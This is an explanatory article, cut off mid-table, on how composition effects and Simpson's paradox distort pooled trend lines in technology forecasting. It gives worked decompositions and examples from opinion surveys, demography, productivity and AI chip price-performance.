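# Composition effects in technology forecasting: trend lines that mix different kinds of systems

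## How one trend line can misdescribe every system in it

Technology forecasters estimate how fast some measure of a technology is changing and project that rate forward. The measure may be the speed of a chip, the price of a computation, or the training compute of an AI model, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in its final training run. An analyst typically plots systems released over several years by date and value, fits a straight line, and takes the growth rate from its slope. Part of that slope may come from a change in the mix of systems in the data rather than from change within any one kind of system. That part is the composition effect, and it can be large enough that the line shows a growth rate no kind of system has ever had.

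### Reading a slope on a log plot

Growth plots usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 10 million. This keeps old systems visible even though computing speeds range over many factors of ten. On an ordinary axis, all but the latest few systems would lie flat along the bottom. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year also forms a straight line on a log axis, instead of curving upward more and more steeply, so a single number, the slope, describes its growth.

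That number is the slope, in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year. A quantity growing at *s* OOMs a year multiplies by 10^*s* each year. Its doubling time is 0.301/*s* years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.

| Slope (OOMs a year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 3 years |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 18 months |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 months |
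| 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3.6 months |

The slope in OOMs a year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 0.301 divided by the doubling time in years. A falling price has a negative slope, and dividing 0.301 by the slope without its minus sign gives the halving time in years. Small differences in slope soon produce large differences in growth. After five years, 0.3 OOMs a year means growth of about 32 times, while 0.5 means about 316 times.

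The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Each point is a different system, so the slope measures how much higher the average log value is among systems released a year later, not how much any one system improved. The difference between the 2020 and 2025 systems is progress if they are of the same kind, but if the 2025 data include a kind that did not exist in 2020, part of the difference comes from that kind's arrival.

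### Two bands and a steep line

A log plot might show two parallel bands of points, both rising gently to the right. The lower band starts at the left edge and the upper one starts halfway across. A line fitted to all the points begins in the lower band, because only that band has points on the left, and ends between the two, so it rises more steeply than either band.

An invented example shows how much steeper a line through mixed groups can be than the trend within each group. Suppose one small system is released every year from 2010 to 2019, and small systems improve by 0.2 OOMs a year. From 2015, one large system is also released every year, always 100 times above that year's small system, so large systems improve by 0.2 OOMs a year too. The group slope, which is the slope of a line through one group alone, is 0.2 for both groups, a doubling every 18 months. The pooled slope, which is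 the slope of a least-squares line through all 15 points regardless of group, is 0.35, a doubling about every ten months. By 2029, the extended pooled line is nearly five times above the large systems' own trend and nearly 500 times above the small systems' trend.

The distortion comes from a change in the mix, meaning each group's share of the systems at a given date. Large systems go from none of the data to half of it in 2015 and then stay at half. A fit to only the years 2015 to 2019 would give exactly 0.2, even though the hundredfold gap between the bands remains. So when the bands are parallel, the trend is distorted only if there is a gap between the groups and the mix shifts over time. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives the same two conditions as necessary for a pooled trend to reverse the trends within its groups.

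### Three degrees of trouble

In the mildest case, the pooled slope lies between the group slopes and describes neither group. If small systems improve by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and large ones by 0.6, the pooled slope could be 0.4. It would then forecast 100-fold growth over five years, which is ten times too high for small systems and ten times too low for large ones.

Even when a pooled trend falls within the range of its groups' trends, most of it can also come from changes in the mix. In *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, the data scientist Allen Downey measured this effect using the General Social Survey of Americans' opinions. He scored each respondent by the percentage of conservative answers they would give to a standard pool of questions. Between 1972 and 2024, the average score fell by 16.4 points, faster than the score within most birth decades. About 11.8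 of those points came from older, more conservative people leaving the population and younger, more liberal people joining it, and about 4.6 came from change within birth years. This split assumes that every birth year shifts by the same amount in a given survey year. Downey checked that assumption by fitting each birth decade separately, and found every decade flat or declining.

The two-band example is worse because its pooled slope lies outside the range of the group slopes. Statisticians call the general pattern the amalgamation paradox, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces to I. J. Good and Yashaswini Mittal. Downey, in *Simpson's Paradox and Education*, found a clear case in answers to a question about whether a public library should remove a book written against religion. Support for keeping the book rose among people with less education.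 Over the same decades, more Americans reached the higher levels of education, where support was already greater. As a result, the overall slope was steeper than that of any education group. Downey notes that this would surprise anyone who expected the overall slope to be like a weighted average of the group slopes.

Simpson's paradox in the strict sense is rarer. Every group moves in the same direction, but the pooled trend vanishes or reverses. The two bands can also produce this if the order of arrival changes. Suppose the large systems run from 2010 to 2019 and the small ones, 100 times below them, appear only in 2015. Both still improve at 0.2 OOMs a year, but the pooled slope drops to 0.05, a doubling time of nearly six years. If the small systems are 1,000 times below, the pooled slope turns slightly negative, so the technology appears to be declining even though both kinds of system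 are improving.

The same pattern occurs in real data. Alipourfard and colleagues cite a study of the discussion site Reddit in which average comment length fell over time, although it rose among the users who had joined in any given year. Later joiners wrote shorter comments than early joiners, which lowered the overall average. *Yule-Simpson's Paradox in Research* (Goltz and Smith, 2010) reports that the average US verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, stayed at about 504 from 1981 to 2002, while the average of every racial and ethnic group rose by between 8 and 27 points. The share of test-takers from lower-scoring groups had grown.

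### Yule, Simpson and the name

The problem is much older than computing. In 1903 the British statistician George Udny Yule, in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, described the fallacies that arise from "the mixing of distinct records". He imagined a trait that nobody inherits, but that half of all fathers and sons have and only a tenth of mothers and daughters. He then combined equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter records. In the combined data, 30% of all offspring have the trait, but about 43% of the offspring of parents with the trait have it. This is because parents with the trait are mostly fathers, so the offspring recorded with them are mostly sons, who have the trait more often than daughters. Yule called the result a large but "illusory inheritance".

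Yule's closing remark, about continuous variables, comes closest to describing trend lines. If two sets of records each show zero correlation, pooling them creates a spurious one unless at least one of the variables has the same mean in both sets. Yule credits the full treatment to Karl Pearson, who had published on it a few years before. The same result applies when log performance is plotted against date. If neither of two kinds of systems is improving, a single trend line fitted to both will still slope unless they have the same average date or the same average log performance.

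Edward H. Simpson's 1951 paper used a medical example, whose numbers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Among 20 men, 61% of the treated and 57% of the untreated recovered. Among 32 women, the figures were 44% and 40%. Treatment went with better recovery in both sexes, but across all 52 patients, exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. The difference disappeared because women recovered less often and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated. An example in which combining the groups fully reverses the difference had already appeared in 1934, in an exercise for logic students by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Colin Blyth named the effect Simpson's paradox in 1972, as Silver (2026) recounts in *Beyond Popular Science*.

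### How often the sign flips

In *Old optimists and young pessimists*, Downey looked for new cases because textbooks tend to repeat the same few. He plotted answers to about 120 General Social Survey questions over time and split the respondents by nine characteristics, such as race, religion, education and decade of birth. Of the roughly 1,000 combinations, about 10 met the strict test, in which all groups move one way and the total moves the other.

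Even those 10 were mostly weak, because the real trend was usually curved and the slope of a straight line meant little. Downey examines one example, support for legal abortion when a married woman wants no more children. The fitted slope is negative in every education group and positive overall, but in every group support fell until the 1990s and then rose, so a straight line describes neither phase. When the data are cut off at 2002, they show a real composition effect. Support fell substantially in every group but hardly moved overall, because more people had college degrees.

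In one case that held up, the belief that people mostly try to be helpful became more common over time among Americans born in the same decade, for every decade of birth, but less common in the population as a whole. It fell overall because Americans born before 1940, who thought better of others than later generations did, were dying.

A wider search found an even lower rate. Downey (2021), in *In Search Of*, no longer limited the search to changes over time and compared 119 opinion questions with one another under 12 groupings. Of 84,118 combinations, 594 gave computing errors and 19 of the rest were reversals, about one in 4,400. He judged many of the 19 to be noise. He ends with a looser count of about 100 examples in almost 100,000 combinations, which is still only one in a thousand. Silver cites a higher theoretical rate, from a 2009 calculation by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman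 that 1 in 60 random tables of Simpson's type (two treatments, two outcomes, two groups) contains a reversal. This is a rough guide at best, because real data are not random tables.

The 2025 study *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, by contrast, found that redundant reversals, in which the same pattern appears repeatedly under different descriptions of the data, are frequent in real datasets. The number of reversals evidently depends a good deal on how many ways someone divides the data and whether they count repeats of the same pattern separately.

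These rates don't give the probability that a particular dataset contains a reversal. Most of Downey's combinations had no strong reason to contain one, and several of his better examples come from groupings where the population's mix of generations or schooling had changed. US wages show how such a shift can produce a reversal that matters, and how a change in one group can mean it no longer strictly counts as one. Hern (2013), in *The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson’s Paradox*, relayed figures from The New York Times showing that the median wage after inflation had risen 0.9% since 2000, although it had fallen in all four education groups, by 1.2% among graduates and by 7.9% among high-school dropouts. In Downey's later *Simpson’s paradox and real wages*, which used data to 2019, dropouts were slightly better off than in 2000, so there was no longer a strict reversal.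 The overall rise, by then about 5%, was still larger than the rise in any group, again mainly because more workers had degrees.

Sign flips should be even rarer in technology data than in opinion surveys, because fast growth is much harder to reverse. Opinions within a group often drift by only a few points over decades, so a modest change in the mix of groups can reverse the overall trend. In the two-band example, the small newcomers had to sit about 500 times below the large systems before the pooled slope reached zero. A slope can have the right sign and still be wrong, and this error requires no minimum gap. When the bands are parallel, any gap combined with any drift in the mix changes the slope. An analyst who checked the first version of that example only for a reversal would find no problem and would report a doubling time nearly eight months too short.

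## Calculating how much of a slope comes from the mix

An analyst who knows which group each system belongs to can calculate exactly how much of a pooled slope comes from the mix. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slopes within each group and the slope of a line through the groups' average positions on the plot. That last slope can be far steeper than any group's trend, or can run in the opposite direction, so the pooled slope can fall outside the range of the group slopes.

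### Splitting the least-squares slope

Write *t* for a system's release date and *y* for the logarithm of its performance. Let *T* and *Y* be the averages of these over all systems, and *T*₁ and *Y*₁ the averages over group 1. Least squares gives the pooled slope *b* as

*b* = Σ(*t* − *T*)(*y* − *Y*) / Σ(*t* − *T*)²

where Σ means adding up over all systems. The bottom of the fraction is the squared spread in dates, the sum of the squared distances between each date and the average date.

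The first step is to split each system's distance from the overall average into its distance from its own group's average and that group's distance from the overall average. For a system in group 1,

*t* − *T* = (*t* − *T*₁) + (*T*₁ − *T*)

*y* − *Y* = (*y* − *Y*₁) + (*Y*₁ − *Y*)

Multiplying these two lines gives four products. Two of them combine a distance inside the group with a distance between averages, for example (*t* − *T*₁)(*Y*₁ − *Y*). The distance between averages is the same for every system in the group, and the distances inside the group add up to zero because they are measured from the group's average. Both products therefore drop out of the sum, and the same happens in the bottom of the fraction.

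One sum remains for each group, plus one for the group averages. Call group 1's squared spread in dates *S*₁ and its slope *b*₁. A slope is the top sum divided by the bottom sum, so group 1 contributes *S*₁*b*₁ to the top. The group averages contribute *M* × *m*. Here *m* is the slope of a least-squares line through the group averages, and *M* is the squared spread between the groups' mean dates. Both count each group once for every system in it, so with *n*₁ systems in group 1, *M* = *n*₁(*T*₁ − *T*)² + *n*₂(*T*₂ − *T*)² + … The result is

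*b* = (*S*₁*b*₁ + *S*₂*b*₂ + … + *M* × *m*) / (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *M*)

This formula is exact for any data and any grouping, even when the groups have different slopes or don't follow straight lines. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves a shorter form that replaces the group slopes with a single average slope. Huang credits an equivalent formula for correlations to Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950).

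### Which slopes count most

If every group has the same mean date, *M* is zero and the last term drops out. The pooled slope is then an average of the group slopes, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them, however far apart the groups' levels are. That is why the fit to 2015–2019 in the earlier example of small and large systems recovered their true slope. A pooled slope can fall outside that range only if the mean dates differ and *m* is also outside it.

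The groups that cover many years and contain many releases get the most weight. A group with one release a year for *n* years has a squared spread of *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, which is 10 for five years and 82.5 for ten. Doubling the number of years therefore gives a group about eight times the weight, while doubling the number of releases per year over the same period only doubles it. In the same example, the small systems have ten years of data and get 73% of the weight, while the large systems have five years and get 9%. The remaining 18% goes to the line through the two group averages, which rises by one OOM a year and so lifts the pooled slope from 0.2 to 0.35.

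Analysts often try to remove the composition effect by fitting parallel lines, with one common slope and a separate starting level for each group. This takes *M* out of the formula but keeps the other weights. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) explains that the common slope is a variance-weighted average of the groups' own slopes, an interpretation it credits to Angrist (1998). If a ten-year group improves by 0.2 OOMs a year and a newer five-year group by 0.6, the common slope is 0.24, close to the older group's rate. A formal test can help show whether the groups share a slope.

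With three or more groups, the line through the group averages that gives *m* has to weight each group by its number of systems. For example, three groups might have mean dates in years 1, 3 and 5 and mean log values of 0, 1 and 1, with ten systems in each of the first two groups and one in the last. The correct *m* is 0.40, but an unweighted line has a slope of 0.25, and the identity does not hold with that value. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) derives the same requirement for a more complicated regression. In that regression, the weighted and unweighted versions agree if group size is unrelated both to the groups' average position on the horizontal axis and to their distance from the fitted line. The difference is sometimes tiny, as in Robinson's main example, where the weighted correlation is 0.946 and the unweighted one is 0.944.

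### A worked example with two groups

Suppose group A has one system in each of years 0 to 3, with a log value of 0.1*t* in year *t*, and group B has one in each of years 2 to 5, with a log value of 1 + 0.1*t*. Both groups grow by 0.1 OOMs a year, so their values double every three years. In any given year, the value on B's trend line is ten times the value on A's.

Group A has a mean date of year 1.5 and a mean log value of 0.15, and group B has a mean date of year 3.5 and a mean log value of 1.35. A line through those two points rises by 1.2 in two years, so *m* is 0.6. The overall mean date is year 2.5, one year from each group's mean date, so for the eight systems *M* = 8 × 1² = 8. Within each group, the distances of the dates from the group's mean are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 years, and their squares add up to 5.

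| | Group A | Group B | Line through the group averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope (OOMs a year) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Squared spread in dates | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the weight | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Slope × squared spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 |

The last row adds up to 5.8, and the squared spreads add up to 18. The pooled slope is 5.8/18, or 0.32 OOMs a year, which means a doubling about every 11 months instead of every three years. By year 10, the pooled line gives a value about 15 times that of group B's own line and nearly 150 times that of group A's.

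The composition effect here is 0.22 OOMs a year, which is the pooled slope of 0.32 minus the slope of 0.1 that both groups share. *DIRECT* (2026), a study of how visual content affects audiences, gives a formula for this difference, based on work by the economist Yair Mundlak (1978). The difference equals the weight on the line through the groups' averages, multiplied by the gap between that line's slope and the average slope inside the groups. In the example, this is 0.44 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.22. If the groups' mean dates are close together, the weight is small, so even a steep line through the averages changes the pooled slope very little.

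If group B moves down by two OOMs, its log values become −1 + 0.1*t*, which puts it ten times below A's line. The slope within each group and all the weights stay the same, but the line through the averages now falls by 0.4 a year. The pooled slope becomes (0.5 + 0.5 − 3.2)/18, or −0.12, which is a halving about every two and a half years.

Huang proves that such a reversal happens exactly when the trend between the groups and the average trend inside them have opposite signs and the between-group contribution is larger in magnitude. Here the between-group contribution is −3.2 and the within-group contribution is 1.0. The online *Simpson's Paradox Visualiser* draws all three kinds of line on one plot and identifies the line through the group averages as the source of the reversal.

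In this example, the pooled slope falls to zero when B is 0.45 OOMs (a factor of 2.8) below A's line, so a gap well under tenfold is enough to flip the sign. In the earlier example of small and large systems, the factor was about 500. Growth within the groups was twice as fast, so the change in mix had to offset more growth. The newcomers' share also rose only about a third as fast, relative to the pooled fit, because they arrived late in a long series.

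### The group as a missing variable

Econometricians usually call this error omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a relevant variable, the coefficients on variables correlated with it include some of its effect. In a pooled trend line, the omitted variable is the group each system belongs to, so the slope over time includes the effect of changes in the mix of groups.

Let *D* be 1 for systems in group B and 0 for those in group A. The full regression, with parallel lines for the two groups, is

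*y* = *a* + *βt* + *γD* + *e*

where *a* is A's starting level, *β* is the common slope, *γ* is the gap between the lines in OOMs and *e* is whatever the lines fail to explain. The pooled slope is the covariance of *y* with *t*, divided by the variance of *t*. Substituting the full regression for *y* splits that covariance into three parts. The part from *βt* gives *β*. The part from *e* is zero, because least squares leaves errors that have no correlation with the variables in the regression. That leaves the part from *γD*, so

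pooled slope = *β* + *γθ*

where *θ* is the slope of a line fitted to *D* against date. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, goes through the same steps for regressions with any number of other variables.

The bias is the product of *γ*, the gap between the groups, and *θ*, the rate at which group B's share of releases rises along a fitted line. If either is zero, there is no bias. In the worked example, the gap is 1 OOM and the share rises by 22 percentage points a year, so the bias is 0.22 OOMs a year, as before.

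In a mailing-list discussion archived as East Carolina University's *The Reversal Paradox (Simpson's Paradox)*, the psychologist Karl Wuensch describes a study of university pay that has almost the same structure as a trend line, with years of service in place of the date and academic ranks as the groups. W. L. McCulley and R. G. Downey found that staff with more years of service earned more, but that once they took rank into account, more years of service went with lower pay. Higher ranks pay more, and people with long service hold them more often. McCulley and Downey attributed the decline within ranks to universities having to offer competitive salaries to new staff while giving only small raises to those who stay. Wuensch notes that other explanations are possible, such as weaker performance among senior staff. The regression can separate the effect of rank from that of service, but it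 can't show why the remaining trend exists.

An analyst who suspects a changing mix but has no group labels can still use the formula to limit how much the mix could contribute. A share cannot rise above 100%, so if releases are spread evenly over *L* years, *θ* can be at most about 1.5/*L*. It reaches that value when one group replaces the other entirely halfway through. Over ten years, the mix can therefore add at most about 0.15 OOMs a year if the parallel groups differ by a factor of 10, or 0.3 if they differ by a factor of 100. The same limit applies to any number of parallel groups if the gap is measured from the lowest to the highest. A pooled slope of 0.5 OOMs a year over ten years could not come mainly from a hidden mix of systems that differ only by a factor of 10.

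Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a more general method for unmeasured variables, and Strezhnev adapts it to grouped data. The method expresses the possible bias in terms of the share of the remaining variation that the unmeasured variable explains in the outcome and the share it explains in the supposed cause. An analyst can then calculate how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

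### A mix that changes from year to year

The least-squares identity covers a whole period at once. A second identity describes what happens at each moment. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the groups' shares at a given date, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on their log levels. The average log level is

*Y* = *s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + …

Both the shares and the levels can change, so the product rule of calculus gives two terms for each group. With a prime (′) for the rate of change per year,

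*Y*′ = (*s*₁*y*₁′ + *s*₂*y*₂′ + …) + (*s*₁′*y*₁ + *s*₂′*y*₂ + …)

The first bracket is the growth within the groups, weighted by their shares. The second bracket is the composition effect, which is each share's rate of change multiplied by that group's level.

The shares always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to zero. If all groups have the same level, the second bracket is that level times zero, so the changing mix has no effect. With two groups, one share falls as fast as the other rises, and the second bracket reduces to *s*₂′(*y*₂ − *y*₁), which is again the gap between the groups times the drift in the mix.

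If B's share in the worked example instead rises steadily from zero to 100% over five years, the average grows by 0.3 OOMs a year, of which 0.1 comes from progress inside the groups and 0.2 from the mix. By year 5 there are no A systems left to replace, so growth drops to 0.1 OOMs a year. A forecast that extended the 0.3 trend to year 10 would be ten times too high. The average up to year 5 would show no sign of the break, since it follows a straight line.

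The average and its trend depend on whether the shares are of releases or of something else, such as the chips customers buy.

The mix's contribution in a given year also depends on whether the analyst averages the logarithms or the raw values. In the example, without progress inside the groups, the switch from A to B adds 1 OOM over five years either way. The average of the logs rises by 0.2 OOMs each year, but the log of the raw average rises by 0.45 in the first year alone, because a few systems with ten times the performance raise a raw average quickly. A plot of raw averages can therefore show a burst of growth just after a new class appears, followed by a slowdown, even if the share of the new class rises at a constant rate.

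Demographers use the second identity in a slightly different form. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove that the change in an average equals the average change plus a covariance between the groups' levels and the growth rates of their sizes. The two forms are equivalent because a group's share rises when its size grows faster than the total. The mix raises the average when the groups with high levels grow fastest.

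By their figures, falling death rates at given ages would have lowered the Netherlands' national death rate by 0.075 per thousand people each year between 1991 and 1997, but the changing age structure added 0.087, so the national rate rose slightly. World life expectancy still rose in the 1980s, but its annual gain of 0.26 years was less than the average of 0.31 within countries, because populations grew more slowly in countries where people lived longer.

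Vaupel and Canudas Romo also apply the formula to growth rates. If every country's population grows at its own constant rate, the world's growth rate still increases, because the fastest-growing countries make up more and more of the total. The speed of that increase equals the variance of the countries' growth rates. Around the start of 1979, national growth rates were falling on average, but this effect was larger, so the world's population growth was still accelerating. The same thing happens to a total made up of different kinds of technology. If two groups start at equal size and grow by 0.2 and 0.6 OOMs a year, their total grows by 0.4 OOMs a year at first and by almost 0.6 five years later, though neither group has sped up.

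### Related methods in sociology and economics

Robinson warned sociologists against drawing conclusions about people from data on areas, as they often did. In the 1930 US census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals but 0.946 across the averages of nine large regions. The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate changed sign, from 0.118 across individuals to −0.619 across regions. Robinson calls the equation that links these figures one of the basic equations of the analysis of covariance, so the algebra was already standard in 1950. A forecaster who plots one average for each class of product, and reads the resulting line as progress within a class, makes the mistake Robinson warned against.

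In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two populations, into a composition part and a remaining part. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) write out her formula in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. The composition part is the difference in each group's share multiplied by the average of that group's two rates, summed over all groups. The remaining part is the difference in each group's rate multiplied by the average of its two shares, also summed over all groups. The same algebra works for average log performance at two dates.

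In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression-based method for studying wage gaps, and neither cited Kitagawa. Their approach separates the part of a gap that comes from different characteristics, such as schooling, from the part that comes from different pay for the same characteristics. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method, where the outcome is yes or no and all the characteristics are categories.

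If levels and shares both change a lot between two dates, the size of the composition effect depends on a convention. Suppose group B's share rises from 25% to 75% in two years, while A's log value goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and B's from 1.2 to 1.8. The average log value rises by exactly 1 OOM, and an analyst can split that rise in at least three ways:

| Shares applied to growth inside the groups | Growth inside the groups | Mix | Interaction |
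| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting shares | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two shares (Kitagawa) | 0.4 | 0.6 | none |
| Final shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

The interaction in the first row arises because the group that gained share also improved faster. The other two conventions assign it to one of the other columns or divide it between them. None of the rows is wrong, but one analyst could report that growth inside the groups was 30% of the total while another, using the same data, reported 50%. This difference shrinks when the dates are closer together and disappears in the continuous identity.

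Productivity economists have often faced this problem. An industry's productivity is an average over its plants, and it can rise because plants improve, because better plants gain market share, or because plants open and close. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) compared studies of these effects from several countries. The share of growth that came from improvement within plants ranged from 23% to 100% for multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. For labor productivity it ranged from 79% to 120%, where a figure above 100% means that the other changes lowered productivity on balance. These ranges reflect both differences in method and real differences between periods and industries. In US manufacturing, for example, the contribution from within plants was negative from 1977 to 1982 and large and positive in the following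 five years.

Foster and colleagues prefer starting shares with a separate interaction term, because averaged shares count some of the reallocation as growth inside plants. But they point out that averaged shares are less sensitive to errors in the data. If a plant overstates its working hours at one date, its share of the industry's labor looks too large and its productivity too low, and the method with starting shares records the error as a false interaction.

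They also correct a mistake in earlier work on plants that open and close. Suppose every plant has a productivity of 5, new plants hold 20% of the market at the end, and plants that closed held 10% at the start. Earlier methods would have shown a gain of 0.5 from turnover (20% of 5 minus 10% of 5) and a loss of 0.5 from the plants that stayed open. Every term should be zero, because no plant's productivity has changed. Measuring each plant's productivity as its distance from the industry average gives that result.

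Technology data are an extreme case of turnover. A chip doesn't get faster after its release, and a model's final training run doesn't get bigger once it's finished. If an analyst treated each system as its own group, growth within groups would be zero and all progress would come from new systems replacing old ones. The analyst therefore has to sort systems into kinds before separating progress within each kind from changes in the mix, and finer sorting can shift growth from one part to the other.

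## Choosing the trend that answers the question

An analyst who has separated progress within groups from changes in the mix still has to decide which to project. A forecast of what customers will own has to include any real shift to better products, but a forecast for one kind of product should leave that shift out. The data can't settle the choice, because two analysts with the same table but different questions may need to make opposite decisions.

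### One table, two right answers

In 1981 the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick told two stories about one set of 80 cases. In the medical story, some patients get a treatment and some recover. In the farming story, a grower plants white or black seeds and some plants give a high yield. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, reproduces the counts:

| Recoveries, or high-yield plants | Treated (white seed) | Untreated (black seed) |
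| --- | --- | --- |
| Men (tall plants) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women (short plants) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone (all plants) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

A doctor should withhold the treatment, because both men and women did better without it. Also trusting the bottom row would mean treating only patients whose sex the doctor didn't know, which Novick called ridiculous. The grower, however, should trust the bottom row and plant white seeds, because nobody knows a plant's height when sowing the seed. White seeds grew into tall plants three times as often as black seeds did, and tall plants yield more.

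Pearl (2013) recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that Lindley and Novick explained the difference through exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if swapping one for another would not change what anyone expects of them. A new male patient is exchangeable with the men in the table who got the same treatment, and a new white seed is exchangeable with all 40 white seeds, whatever height they reached. So the relevant group is the one the new case resembles, given what the decision-maker knows at the time.

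If the doctor doesn't know a patient's sex, the right estimate weights the recovery rates for men and women by their shares of the population. With equal numbers of men and women, that gives 40% recovery with treatment and 50% without, the reverse of the bottom row. The bottom row is misleading because three-quarters of the treated patients were men. Christensen suspects that whoever collected the data fixed those proportions in advance, because every combination of sex and treatment contains either 10 or 30 patients.

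The same reasoning applies to technology forecasts. A forecaster who knows that the next system will be large should use the trend for large systems. If its size is unknown, the forecaster should forecast each group separately and weight the forecasts by the shares expected at the target date. A pooled line instead uses the shares in the database and extrapolates their drift. That line can be used to predict the next entry in the database, provided the mix keeps shifting as before.

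Some groupings are useless for forecasting even if they fit the past well. For example, an analyst might get two well-fitting trend lines by separating AI models that became popular from those that didn't. But nobody knows at launch whether a new model will become popular, so nobody can tell which line it will follow.

### Pearl's rule, and the trouble with time

Lindley and Novick deliberately avoided the language of causes, which they thought poorly defined. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, argues that causes explain the whole difference. In the medical story, sex influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. In the farming story, seed color influences height. Pearl's "back-door" rule turns this into a test for whether to split the data by a third variable when estimating the effect of a cause on an outcome. The analyst should split if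 two conditions hold:

- The cause does not affect the third variable.
- Splitting by the third variable blocks every path that links the cause to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the cause.

Such a path creates an association that the cause did not produce. One runs between treatment and recovery through sex, and comparing men with men and women with women blocks it. Height fails the first condition, so the grower should analyze all the plants together.

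A third variable can be the wrong one to split by even if it came before the treatment. Suppose one hidden factor influences both the treatment and some earlier measurement, while a separate hidden factor influences both that measurement and recovery. Splitting by the measurement then links the two hidden factors and creates a false association between treatment and recovery. Pearl illustrates this with two coins tossed independently. Once someone reveals that at least one landed tails, seeing heads on the first proves that the second is tails. He also builds an example with five extra variables, in which the correct answer alternates between the split and the combined data as the analyst adjusts for one more variable each time. So dividing data more finely does not steadily bring an analyst closer to the right answer, and in some cases neither the split nor the combined data gives it.

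Pearl also cites a theorem that helps explain why changing groups are confusing. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every group and doesn't change the groups' relative sizes, it also makes the outcome more likely overall. In technology data covering several years, those sizes usually change.

If we loosely apply the rule to a trend line, treating the date as the cause and the kind of system as the third variable, it favors the pooled trend for measuring total change. New kinds appear as time passes, so the kind of system is partly a result of the date. Splitting by kind leaves only the change that would have happened without the new kinds. Both quantities can matter. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, by Dong, Cai and Zhao, describes a well-known example. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to graduate study,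 yet most departments showed no significant bias against women. The university-wide figures include the effect of which departments men and women applied to. The departmental figures are the ones to use for judging whether admissions committees discriminated.

Dong and colleagues object, however, that Pearl's analysis does not cover every case, and one of their counterexamples involves data that trend over time. In this hypothetical example, researchers measure the heights of 20 American six-year-olds and the mathematical knowledge of 20 Chinese six-year-olds every year for six years, pairing the children in an arbitrary fixed order. Height and mathematical knowledge are unrelated in any one year but strongly associated across all six, because the American children grow while the Chinese children learn. Dong and colleagues argue that the year is not a common cause of both, because time is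 not a cause at all. Each child's height this year depends on the same child's height last year, so they would draw two separate chains of yearly values, one for height and one for mathematics. They accept that their view of time is open to dispute.

This objection matters for technology, where engineers usually build each generation on the one before. The date on a plot stands in for research, factories and budgets, which do cause progress. Treating the date as a cause is good enough for deciding whether to include the mix, but it does not make the resulting slope a causal effect. To predict the effect of a cut in research budgets, a forecaster has to replace the date with the budget and check whether budgets also change which kinds of systems companies build.

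A more practical dispute concerns third variables that the cause does affect. Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, criticizes Pearl's treatment of them, and Christensen agrees that they can still be worth studying. He replaces sex in the table with blood pressure measured after treatment begins. Blood pressure can't guide the first choice of treatment, but an untreated patient who turns out to have low pressure has good reason to switch. A grower, however, can't change the seed after the plant turns out to be short. Like the patient, many forecasters can start with a weighted forecast and switch to a single group's trend once they learn what kind of system is coming.

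### What a dollar spent on AI chips bought

A 2026 series by the research organization Epoch AI shows how much can depend on this choice. It tracks the computing performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip doesn't score higher merely for using lower precision. Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, which gives an average across chips weighted by spending.

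That average rose by about 49% a year (0.17 orders of magnitude), doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But this rate doesn't describe either of the two phases it covers. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, replaced its H100 and H200.

The table below compares the second quarter of 2024 with the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The shares and overall averages are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

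| Chip | Performance per dollar, Q2 2024 | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 | Share of spending, Q2 2024 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
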